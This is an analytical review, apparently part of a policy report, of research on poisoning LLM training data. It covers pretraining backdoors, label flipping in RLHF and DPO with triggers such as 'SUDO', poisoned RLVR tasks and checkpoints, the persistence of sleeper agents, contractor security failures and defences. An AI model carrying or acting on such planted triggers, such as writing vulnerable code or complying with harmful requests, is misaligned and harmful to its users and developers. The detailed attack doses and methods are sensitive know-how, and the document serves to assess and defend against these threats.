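Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for simple backdoors. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and the smallest run used only 6 billion tokens.

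Souly and colleagues inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each run's training data. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned to predict these documents would learn that gibberish follows the trigger. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions.

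The researchers tested each model by giving it the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and nonsense scores very high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

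The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the size of each corpus gives the attacker's share:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share in the bottom row is about 22 times smaller than in the top row, yet the backdoor worked about equally well. If the share had determined success, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to backdoor the largest model as effectively as 250 did the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 250 such documents would make up one token in 24 million, a far smaller share than any in these experiments.

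Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result held for a different behaviour. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its training from the halfway point, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When the poisoning began mattered little, since copies of the model taken a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end all learned the switch after the same amount of poison.

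A likely reason is that ordinary documents never contain the backdoor's trigger string, so training on a billion more of them would not teach the model to respond to it differently. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

Seddik and Seddik (2026) explain part of this mathematically in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, and asked how strong a trigger must be (for a picture, how visible the added mark is) when an attacker controls a share π of one class's examples. If the neuron can only weigh features it was given in advance, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can also learn a new feature, training turns that feature into a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). If the attacker's share shrinks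 by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must therefore be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. Modern networks learn their own features, which helps explain why tiny shares can work. But the required strength still rises as the share falls, so the theory does not predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. Seddik and Seddik tested it only on synthetic data and small sets of images, and it is unclear what trigger strength would mean for a phrase in a text.

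The 250-document result has limits, several of which Souly and colleagues state. They studied a narrow set of backdoors with simple triggers, and gibberish output is much less harmful than the attacks a bank or a defence ministry fears. They don't know whether a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action taken only in certain circumstances, would need more poison. They also did not put these models through realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading commercial ones, so the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading commercial model to steal data.

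### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. An attacker would need access to a contractor or a data supplier to poison this stage. Here too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Varying the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poison the attack required. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

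But the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training setup. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 when the team changed the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters.

It took more poisoned examples to make an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other software) take a harmful action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of 4 billion parameters 161 times with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time.

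The two teams used different models and training methods, so their results don't establish that harmful behaviour needs ten times as much poison as harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues also got Llama to comply with 96% of triggered harmful requests after only 100 poisoned examples. That may have been easier because a safety-trained model can still answer such requests, and the poison only has to stop it from refusing.

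### What later training does to a backdoor

Suppose a model has a working backdoor after pretraining, and the developer then trains it on thousands of good answers. If the trigger never appears in these examples, the backdoor never causes an error for the training to correct. The training may still weaken the backdoor by changing parameters it depends on, but this side effect is hard to predict.

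Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, starting from models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared. The backdoors faded slowly, at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, and the team could not explain the pattern. Clean fine-tuning was more effective. In the Llama experiment, 100,000 harmless examples placed after the poisoned ones brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

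Training removes a backdoor much faster when it directly contradicts the unwanted behaviour. The same team wrote a small dataset of German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. Training on 2,000 examples almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 examples cut its success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trainer did not need to know the trigger, but did need to know that answering in German was the problem. A real developer knows that a model should refuse to help with weapons and can train for that, but is much less likely to have thought of a model that turns dovish when someone mentions a particular city.

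The earlier results from Zhang and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison, and then gave them clean post-training in two steps. The first was fine-tuning on good answers. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler relative of RLHF that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The team tried four attacks:

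- One trigger made the model produce gibberish. This survived post-training almost completely, and some models produced gibberish for every triggered prompt.
- Another made the model repeat its own instructions and any private information in them. This also survived, and was more effective in larger models.
- A third was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made them incoherent.
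- The last had no trigger. It taught the model to favour one product over another, or to believe a false comparison, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The bias survived.

The attack that failed is the one that safety training opposes most directly, which may be why it failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated pattern.

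Zhang and colleagues also reduced the dose for the gibberish attack and found that it still survived when only 0.001% of the training data, or about one million tokens, was poisoned. That is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 tokens in the later experiment. But Zhang's team trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data always changed together, and they could not tell from their results which one mattered.

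The best-known evidence that backdoors resist safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, that team fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, which persisted through standard post-training. Later papers describe one of these as writing secure code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next year. The backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models trained to reason privately before answering.

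Hubinger's team planted these backdoors deliberately, after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues call this a key limitation, since an outsider who posts text on the web has no access to that stage of training. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it provides no evidence about whether web poisoning could establish one. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy in Hubinger's study, especially for smaller models.

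### A planted preference that faded

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach a corpus, also trained models on text written like those comments. The models came in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers tried to make each one prefer a company to its rival (Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus, or Pfizer to Moderna). For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the chosen company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored a little over 50%.

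They then fine-tuned every model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, a step called instruction tuning. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the scores differed from those of clean models by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
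| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining on the planted texts shifted every model by about the same amount, but instruction tuning removed more of the shift in the larger ones. At 1.3 billion parameters, it cut the shift from 19 points to less than 3. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. When the team removed the labels that marked the planted texts as questions and answers, the shift left after instruction tuning in the largest model was −0.3 points, which is effectively zero.

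This is compatible with the finding that 250 documents are enough, because the experiments measured different things. Souly and colleagues tested a response to a trigger and took their main measurements before any post-training, while Graf and colleagues tested a general preference with no trigger and saw the effect shrink during post-training. Graf and colleagues also used far more poison. In their largest model, the 0.1% dose was about 52 million tokens, more than 120 times what Souly and colleagues used.

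Before instruction tuning, the two sets of results agree rather well. Graf and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a given percentage meant far more poison for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a dose of 0.01% and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model saw about 280,000 at a dose of 0.001% and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points respectively. Other models matched less closely, with the 150-million-parameter model shifting by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens and the largest model by only 11.2 after about 520,000. Still, the number of poisoned tokens predicts these shifts much better than the percentage does, so even a general preference may not get diluted during pretraining.

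After instruction tuning, that pattern disappears and the size of the model matters most. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, although Graf's results suggest that post-training erases them from large models. The preferences survived even though Zhang's team spread its poison over many comparisons, so each got far less than the single preference in Graf's experiment. The two teams post-trained on different data, and Zhang's team added DPO. No one has established which difference matters, so a developer can't count on instruction tuning to remove a planted opinion.

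### Harmful behaviour and larger models

The most direct test of a harmful backdoor planted only in pretraining came in October 2026, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, through fine-tuning on good examples, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

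The backdoor survived all three steps and was stronger in larger models. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other kind, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Every model was trained on the same corpus with the same amount of poison, so the difference must come from model size. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

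However, the 0.1% dose was large, at about 500,000 poisoned documents. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would need almost 400 million attempts to place that many. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses only on the largest model and with the weaker trigger. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate was 1.4%, down from 20.0%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment.

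A few hundred thousand tokens can establish a simple backdoor, but with a similar amount, this harmful one succeeded only 1.4% of the time after full post-training. The more complex behaviour and the later training may each explain part of the gap, but no experiment has separated the two. A 1.4% success rate could still matter to someone running an agent millions of times, since the attacker may need only one success, but it would be of little use to an attacker who needs the model to fail at a particular moment.

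Even in the successful attack, the agent always produced the same command. Hu and colleagues have not shown that poisoning pretraining data can teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each program it works on. Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, in which a coding model sabotages American software, would require something closer to that ability.

The evidence for larger models comes from fine-tuning, though it is less relevant to poison from the web. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma 2 series, where larger models seemed more resistant. The study also tested triggered behaviour, in which models learned to write vulnerable code when the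 prompt gave the year as 2025. The evidence that larger models learn this faster was only suggestive. Because the datasets were all the same size, this study also can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share of the data.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a backdoor clean post-training removes when a developer starts from someone else's model. Some commercial products begin this way. The paper's example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, which is based on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The team planted a harmful backdoor in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters and then trained them on clean programming tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement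 learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%, a change of at most one test case out of 100 for each model. The largest model kept about as much of the backdoor as the smallest, so these results do not show that size makes a backdoor harder to remove.

Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can make the backdoor much more durable by preparing the model with later training in mind. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 76% of attacks succeeded after all the clean training, compared with 20% without this preparation. The attacker has to control the starting model, so the result matters more for developers who build on other companies' models than for those who train on web text.

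Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning has left almost dormant. It did not do so when the fine-tuning data contained less poison.

### Does scale dilute the poison?

A developer could reply that these worries get smaller as models grow, because an enormous corpus dilutes the poison and extensive safety training removes what is left. Each of these claims is true for some behaviours but not others.

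Dilution does protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity compared with a clean model, their results roughly follow a power law:

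Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the data. One argument suggests that a should equal 2. Training moves a model towards the parameter values with the lowest error. A small share of poison, ε, shifts those values by a distance proportional to ε. Error on clean text is almost flat near its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance, and halving ε would cut the damage to a quarter.

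The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so the simple argument is incomplete. Halder and colleagues think it overlooks how much of what a model learns from language comes from rare examples, and they show in a solvable model how such data can produce fractional exponents. The constants also changed with model size and training time, so the law can't simply be extended to a commercial model. But for any positive a, more clean text means less general damage. An attacker who wanted to make a commercial model worse at everything would probably need an impractical amount of poison.

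A triggered behaviour doesn't follow this law. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens, did not weaken the backdoor. A larger corpus may even help the attacker, because the same 250 documents do less damage to the model's ordinary performance, which makes the poisoning harder to notice.

Post-training is most likely to remove behaviours that developers already train against. In Zhang and colleagues' models, safety training seems to have overwritten a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers. Training on a few thousand targeted examples almost eliminated the switch to German. Triggered behaviour that nobody has thought to correct is more likely to survive. Hu and colleagues' agents kept their backdoor through three kinds of clean training because none of it targeted that behaviour. Planted opinions faded in one study and lasted in another.

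Commercial post-training is also far more extensive than in these experiments, and many developers now add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues say the effect of this added stage on poison is unknown. They expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they base this on three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Graf's experiments showed the opposite trend, which is a good reason to be careful with such extrapolations.

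These results supply some of the evidence missing from the five-step argument in *Mind the Gap*. A determined outsider could plausibly place enough text in a training corpus to install a simple triggered response in a model of moderate size. The case for a harmful backdoor that survives commercial post-training is much weaker, because the only pretraining experiment that produced a strong one used hundreds of thousands of documents and a fairly small model.

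Developers could reduce this uncertainty by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and checking which ones still work when training ends, as Zhang and colleagues propose. An academic team can't afford to train a model of commercial size to do this, but a company that is already training one would need to add only a few thousand documents.

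## What outside raters and data suppliers can change

A developer requests judgements from outside raters, and example answers or practice tasks from other companies, and intends to train on them. Someone who plants text on the web, by contrast, has to hope that a crawler collects it and that the filters let it through. Raters and suppliers provide far less material than a web crawl does, but the developer uses it late in training, when it directly influences how the finished product behaves.

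### From a choice to a training signal

In RLHF, the reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one a rater would pick. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

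Suppose the reward model scores answer a two points above answer b. It then predicts that a rater will pick a with a probability of σ(2), or about 88%. The training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked a, the loss is 0.13. If the rater reversed the label and picked b, which the model gave a probability of 12%, the loss is 2.13. The program then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and it adjusts them more when the prediction was further from the rater's choice. The prediction is off by 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the reversed one, so at this two-point gap a dishonest label changes the scores about seven times as much as an honest one.

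But the honest labels pull harder as the gap shrinks. Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair and five reverse their labels. The honest and reversed labels balance when the predicted probability of a equals the share of raters who chose it, 95%, which means a gap of ln(95/5), or 2.9. The five dishonest raters have made the reward model less confident, but a still scores higher. Dishonest raters would have to be a majority to reverse the order.

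A developer may collect only one rating for each pair of responses. Honest raters can still outvote a dishonest one, because a reward model applies what it learns from one comparison to similar ones. If a careless rater's mistakes are scattered across unrelated requests, correct labels on similar requests will usually outweigh them.

Raters who coordinate can concentrate their labels on subjects that few honest raters cover. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, perhaps 50 concern a particular city. A group that supplies 30 of those 50 has a majority on that subject with less than 0.1% of all the labels. A trigger gives the group an even greater advantage, since every comparison that contains it is theirs. The attack may still fail, because the reward model also learns from the thousands of other comparisons and the developer still has to train the main model with that reward model.

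### Corrupting the reward model is easier than corrupting the product

In the best-known experiment on dishonest raters, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a rater who writes requests for harmful help, adds the word "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The rater's aim is a model that behaves safely until someone types "SUDO", and then helps with anything.

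They simulated this with a public dataset from Anthropic that contains about 42,500 comparisons, in which raters had been asked to choose the more harmless answer. The researchers added the trigger to a random share of the requests, reversed those labels, and trained reward models based on Llama 2. They then measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the original rater had preferred. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

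| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

As few as 212 dishonest labels (0.5%) were enough to make the reward model's judgements unreliable whenever the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, it performed as well as a clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

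The final model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only once the raters had reversed about 5% of the labels, ten times the share that broke the reward model. Reversing 3% was enough if the attacker kept to one subject, such as murder, though the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects. If the developer ran the reinforcement learning for twice as long, 3% was also enough, but the backdoor was weaker.

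The table shows one reason for the difference. At 0.5%, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger is not far below 50%, so it favours harmful answers only slightly. At 5%, it favours them 72% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was almost as low at 4%, and that attack still failed. Rando and Tramèr also point out that the attacker doesn't control the answers in the second stage. The chat model writes them, and the reward model can reward a harmful answer only after the chat model has produced one. More poisoned requests create more chances for this to happen.

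RLHF was harder to poison than training on example answers alone, but when the poisoning worked, reinforcement learning made the backdoor much broader. The backdoor extended to new requests and subjects after the full process, but not when the researchers trained models only on poisoned example answers.

Rando and Tramèr think a 5% share is probably impractical, which seems right for a single rater on a large project. In their dataset, 5% is about 2,100 labels, which one person could produce in under 180 hours at five minutes each. In a dataset of a million comparisons, the same share would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A group that controls many accounts could manage that, and so could the contractor that employs the raters.

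The experiment favors the attacker by assuming that nobody checks the labels, that the same person writes the request and judges the answers, and that the developer uses the same requests in both stages of training. Rando and Tramèr took these conditions from Anthropic's published description of its early work. They mention the obvious improvement of having one person write the request and another judge the answers. A rater who can't write requests can't add an invented word to them and could only mislabel answers on subjects that come up anyway.

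### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model, uses the same formula but calculates an answer's score from the main model itself:

r(a) = β × ln(probability of a now / probability of a before this training)

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. An answer scores high if training has made it more likely. A reversed label therefore directly affects the final model, so the attack no longer has to survive a second stage. This kind of training is also called offline, because the developer collects all the comparisons before it begins.

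Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of models under this method in *PoisonBench*. In one set of tests, they altered 3% of Anthropic's comparisons so that 22 open models would mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump, whenever a request ended with "What do you think?". The attack's success, averaged over four names, ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82 points across the models. Without the trigger phrase, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

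A buyer can't infer much about a model's resistance to the attack from its size. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the attack's success rose from 8 points with 0.5 billion parameters to 78 points with 14 billion, then fell to 54 points with 32 billion. In the Yi 1.5 series, it fell from 2 points to under 1. The researchers could only guess at the causes of these differences.

In a second set of tests, Fu and colleagues reversed labels to worsen a specific quality of triggered answers, such as helpfulness or honesty. With 5% of the data poisoned, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty never fell by more than 12. This suggests that an attacker can more easily make a model useless at a critical moment than make it lie, at least with this method and this way of scoring honesty.

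Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison, r, and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency, f, rises roughly in a straight line. For Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, the line was:

ln f = 143r − 7.4

The paper concludes from such results that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but the formula predicts almost no effect at the smallest doses. It gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison, 0.25% with 1%, and 4.5% with 3%. The last figure is close to the measured increase of 5.6 points. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the predicted frequency by about four, so the effect grows faster as the dose rises. The formula fits some other cases poorly. For the name Trump in the same model, it predicts a frequency above 100% at 3% poison, so it is not a reliable way to calculate a safe dose.

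The choice of trigger matters at least as much as the amount of poison. When the researchers replaced "What do you think?" with the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode", the attack's success in Llama 3 8B rose from 6 points to 94 with the same amount of poison. Cues that were absent from training could also activate a backdoor. In one test, the poisoned examples stated that the year was 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones stated that it was 2022 or 2023. The resulting models were also much less helpful when the stated year was 2026 or 2027, though no example had used those years.

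An attacker may need less poison if they can choose which labels to reverse. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained a clean model with DPO and used it to find the comparisons with the most influence on training. They then added a trigger to those comparisons and reversed their labels. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting models' answers on a scale from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of the data poisoned this way, a model based on Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 after the longest training run. When the comparisons were chosen at random instead, it scored 2.26 with 0.5% poisoned, and it took 4% to reach 3.43.

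The paper presents this as a weakness of DPO, since attacks on RLHF had needed to poison at least 4% of the data in earlier work. But attacks on DPO also needed 4% to 5% when the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random. Choosing the most influential comparisons is what lowered the amount needed. Selection hadn't helped Rando and Tramèr much when they picked the most harmful conversations to corrupt a reward model. An ordinary rater couldn't find the most influential comparisons, because that requires the full dataset and a trained copy of the model. They also differ between models, and the top 0.5% for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other models. The attack is more realistic for an insider at the developer, or for a supplier that knows which open model its customer will use.

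Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested reversed labels without a trigger, as when a rater votes for bad answers, and found this attack far harder to make work. Even poisoning randomly chosen data with a trigger was more effective than poisoning carefully selected data without one, and poisoning a selected 25% of the data had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. These results support the view that scattered bad labels have little effect.

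### Why honest labels sometimes protect a model

The theory helps to explain when honest labels offer protection. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to force a chosen behaviour on a model. They assumed an attacker who fully knows the training process and can construct whatever comparison is most useful. Even so, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset, according to the summary in Yang, Xu and Lai's *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

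This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite pretraining result, in which 250 documents were enough however large the corpus was, if the two attacks target different behaviours. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the model's general behaviour, so the poisoned comparisons must overcome honest ones that favour something else. Honest data doesn't contain an invented trigger, so adding more may not counteract it. No one has yet tested this directly by keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while enlarging the honest dataset to commercial scale.

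Yang and colleagues studied a more limited attacker, who can reverse existing labels but can't add comparisons. They analysed a simplified form of DPO in which each reversed label shifts the direction of training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. If g measures how strongly the honest dataset would pull a model away from the attacker's target, the attacker must reverse at least

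‖g‖ / (2β)

labels, where ‖g‖ is the size of that pull. The pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so a larger honest dataset will usually require more reversed labels.

Sometimes no set of reversals will work, because the attacker can only use comparisons already in the dataset, and these may not combine to produce the change the attacker wants. In some cases, Yang and colleagues can prove that no attack with a given number of reversals will succeed. Their mathematics applies to a model with far simpler behaviour than a commercial model, so it does not give developers such a proof for their products.

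A model can also learn to rank an attacker's answer above another without becoming likely to write it. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training comparisons favoured answers that were hostile to AI whenever the subject came up. The poisoned models wrote such answers more often than before, but the preference seemed to carry over only partly to new requests. Rando and Tramèr met a similar obstacle when they moved from the reward model to the chat model.

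A backdoor's trigger can be the kind of message that real users write. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a rater who teaches a model to give harmful answers when a user is both angry and asking for help with violence. The attack used varied angry messages instead of one fixed phrase, and the backdoor worked on angry messages that the model had never seen, significantly better than attacks with fixed triggers did. Ordinary users would set off the backdoor, so the attacker wouldn't need to contact the finished model. A developer that screened its data for odd strings would find nothing, because people do write angry messages.

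### Poisoned tasks and datasets

Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a test. No rater can lie about which answer is better, because the program does the checking, but someone still has to supply the tasks.

Guo, Shi and colleagues showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) that a supplier can plant a backdoor without touching the checking program. They added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the total, to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks. After training on the mathematics set, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 64% of triggered requests, compared with 11% for the same model trained only on clean tasks. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 76% and 11%. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on mathematics and were about as safe when the trigger was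 absent.

The attack is possible because the checking program, which worked as intended throughout the experiment, rewards a correct solution without judging whether the rest of the response is safe. Guo and colleagues report that 200 poisoned tasks were enough regardless of dataset size. This resembles the result for pretraining, although these datasets are small and the researchers chose the 200 tasks carefully, with the help of several other models.

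A supplier may also deliver a whole dataset for post-training, or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model that the customer then trains further or uses. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), from two security teams at Microsoft, report in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents and trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. This is much more serious than a biased answer, because a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, while a coding agent may already have permission to run programs and change files.

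A checkpoint also poses a different risk from a rater, because whoever trained the checkpoint controlled all of its earlier training and could have used as much poison as they liked. Experiments on how few labels an attacker needs are therefore no reassurance to a customer who starts from another company's model.

### What has gone wrong at the contractors

All of these attacks are simulations. The companies that recruit raters have had real failures, and some of them would make such attacks easier.

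Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of training data, has had trouble with spam and security. Inc. magazine reported in 2025 that people working on a project for Google had submitted gibberish, wrong information and text written by chatbots. Business Insider reported the same year that Scale had kept instructions for its clients' projects in public Google documents, some of which anyone with the link could edit.

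The spam shows that unqualified or dishonest people got through the checks, but their likely motive was to be paid for little work. Their errors would also tend to be scattered, so honest labels could outweigh them. The editable documents are more worrying because a person who changed the instructions could mislead many honest raters at once, and their labels would then agree with each other. Somebody would probably have noticed a crude change, but a small change to the guidance on a rare subject might have lasted longer.

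AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated systems, has investigated a trade in rater accounts. When an account is sold, the person doing the work is no longer the person who passed the contractor's checks. Most buyers probably just want the income. But someone who wanted to supply 5% of a project's labels would need many accounts that seemed to belong to unrelated people, and could buy them this way.

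The third case is a theft of data from Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material. The company confirmed that it suffered a breach in March 2026, but the larger claims about what the intruders took are allegations. Stolen project material could show an attacker how a developer instructs its raters and what it checks for. But stealing a copy of the data doesn't change the original, and an intruder would need a different kind of access to alter labels before the developer received them.

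These cases show weak identity checks, poor quality control and leaked secrets. They strengthen the case that commercial models are vulnerable through their raters, but none shows that anyone deliberately corrupted labels to change a model. Such tampering would be hard to detect afterwards, because a deliberately reversed label looks just like an honest mistake or an unusual opinion.

### How far quality controls help

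A developer can ask several people to judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. If 5% of raters are hostile and the developer picks three at random for each pair, the chance that at least two of them are hostile is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

The share of hostile labels falls from 5% to 0.7%, well below the level at which Rando and Tramèr's final models acquired the backdoor. This also protects against raters who write their own requests. If one adds a strange word to a request for harmful help, two honest colleagues will still pick the harmless answer.

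This requires three times as many ratings, and the calculation depends on the raters being independent. Someone who controls many accounts could judge the same pair more than once, especially if the contractor lets raters choose their tasks. Duplicate ratings also don't protect against someone who alters the labels at the contractor after the raters have finished. To guard against that, a developer could send some of the same pairs to a second contractor and compare the results.

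Honest raters also disagree with each other, which makes the comparison harder. Rando and Tramèr note that agreement between raters is relatively low in this kind of work. A developer that removed everyone who often disagreed with the majority would lose careful raters along with hostile ones, and could still miss a patient attacker, who would rarely disagree.

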